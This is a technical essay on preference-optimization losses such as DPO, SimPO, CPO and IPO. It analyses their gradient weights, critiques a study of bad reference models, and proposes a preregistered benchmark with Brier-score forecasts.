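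Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the RLHF solution orders every pair correctly, but this does not follow. If annotators label each pair many times according to the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's average loss is lowest at exactly $m^*$, whether $m^*$ is positive or negative. If each pair has a single label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, again regardless of the sign of $m^*$. So the condition Yang and colleagues give, which identifies when the ideal solution ranks a pair correctly, does not determine whether DPO matches RLHF.

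The wrong order is common by their count. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$, 45.5% of pairs failed the condition. The term from the scores averaged only 0.20, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the count is close to the share of pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected response more total probability. That total depends strongly on length, and a good answer can easily be less likely than a bad one because it is 50 tokens longer, so counting by average log-probability per token could give a quite different percentage.

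To test the effect on training, Yang and colleagues made deliberately bad reference models by fine-tuning on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO and with their own loss, which subtracts a separate target margin for each pair inside DPO's sigmoid. They call this loss CPO, but it is unrelated to contrastive preference optimization. Their loss left fewer pairs in the wrong order and achieved length-controlled win rates of 24–28%, compared with 15–17% for DPO.

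Both losses have a weight ratio of 1, so the ratio cannot account for a gap of 8 to 12 points. The target margin keeps the weights large for longer. How much longer is unclear, because the published formula divides by the probability of a whole response. At a typical probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, the target would be so large that the weights would never shrink, so the training code presumably uses a different scale.

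Correcting the order may not be the main benefit of Yang and colleagues' loss. They also tried replacing every negative reference margin with zero, which makes DPO measure the actual order of those pairs. That version reached a win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for their loss.

Here the survey category "reference-free" is more useful than the weight ratio. Reference-free losses such as CPO and SimPO depend on the model's current margin, so their weights stay large until the order is right. For the pair whose margin moves from −30 to −10, DPO's weights shrink from 0.05 to 0.012, while the preference part of CPO's weights shrinks only from 0.095 to 0.073. SimPO behaves the same way, but for the order by average log-probability. This doesn't guarantee better answers. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, DPO's was 25.1% and CPO's was 16.0%.

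### Classifying a loss or diagnosing a run

The main objection to the gradient approach is that its predictions depend on the gradients' lengths and cosine as well as the weights, and the lengths and cosine aren't known until the model and data are fixed. On this view, the band can be used to diagnose training runs but not to classify losses.

DPO's formula alone doesn't predict how training will change a model's benchmark scores. Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO with the same training settings on several models and datasets. After training on pairs of code samples, a Llama 3.1 8B model's score on ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1, while the score of a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained on the same pairs rose slightly, from 59.2 to 59.6.

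Defenders of the approach can reply that the weights are known from the formula and that a developer can estimate the rest before training with little compute. The DPO-Shift study measured the inner products of gradients on Llama 3-8B before any preference training. Measuring 500 pairs requires gradients for 1,000 responses, while one pass through UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs requires them for about 120,000. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation further by using only the output side of the network. The output layer's gradients can be computed from the hidden embeddings and predicted probabilities, so they require only a forward pass.

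Suppose such a measurement finds that the rejected gradient is typically 1.2 times as long as the chosen one, with a cosine of 0.9. The band then runs from 1.08 to 1.33. If rejected responses are 1.25 times as long as chosen ones, the forecasts for the first steps are:

| Loss | Starting ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | 1 | Both responses fall |
| KTO, Cal-DPO | 1 | Both fall at first, then the ratio changes |
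| SimPO | 1.25 | Chosen rises, rejected falls |
| CPO | About 21 | Both rise |

These definite forecasts for particular losses could be wrong. The most likely reason is that gradients change during training, as they did under DPO on Pythia-410M. Chen and colleagues also validated their output-side estimate during training, so it is still unclear how well a measurement of the starting model predicts the rest of a run.

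The objection is therefore correct about the loss alone. But the approach classifies combinations of a loss, a model and a dataset, and a developer choosing a loss usually already has the model and dataset. The survey categories have the same problem, because they also give DPO a single label for runs that turn out differently.

### A fair test

A fair test would use losses that neither Yuan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared with their theories, such as Cal-DPO, NCA, ASFT and BDPO. Researchers could derive predictions from the formulas for these losses and record them in advance. NCA's weights start equal, and with $\beta=0.1$ the ratio of chosen to rejected weight rises to about 2 if both log-probabilities fall by 4. NCA should therefore resist a joint fall better than DPO but less strongly than Cal-DPO, whose ratio reaches 7.4 in the same case. ASFT, without its SFT term and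 with its own $\beta$ set to 1, has a ratio of about 6.4 when the two responses are equally long and the rejected one has a typical token probability of 0.135, so it should usually raise the chosen response's probability.

Testing every combination of six losses, four models, three datasets and three random seeds would require 216 runs. The datasets should include safety pairs, many of them with two refusals, and arithmetic pairs whose answers a program can check. Researchers could reverse a known share of the arithmetic labels to measure how sensitive each loss is to labeling errors. They would also have to define each failure beforehand, for example as a fall of more than five percentage points in the refusal rate on new unsafe prompts.

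Tuning needs similar care, because IPO's first gradient can be 200 times as large as DPO's. Each loss should get the same search over learning rates and values of $\beta$, and researchers should compare losses at equal KL divergence from the reference model. They should also judge the answers directly, because Rafailov and colleagues found that neither training loss nor implicit reward accuracy had much relation to win rates.

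Before any run starts, each method would give a probability for every failure:

- The survey forecast uses the failure rate of earlier losses in the same category.
- The formula forecast uses only the weights.
- The full gradient forecast adds gradient lengths and cosines from the starting model.
- The data-only forecast uses the CHES scores of the pairs and is the same for every loss.
- The simplest forecast asks only whether the loss has an SFT term.

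The Brier score would rank the classifications. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure occurs and 0 if not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The 216 runs share six losses and twelve combinations of model and dataset, so they are not independent, and the analysis should estimate its uncertainty by leaving out whole losses and whole combinations.

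The comparison with CHES matters most. If the full gradient forecast does no better than the data-only CHES forecast, knowing the loss adds little, and developers should focus on choosing pairs. If it does better only for losses with an SFT term, the one-question rule is enough. The gradient approach would be worth using if it correctly ranked losses without an SFT term on the same model and data, since the CHES forecast is the same for all of them.
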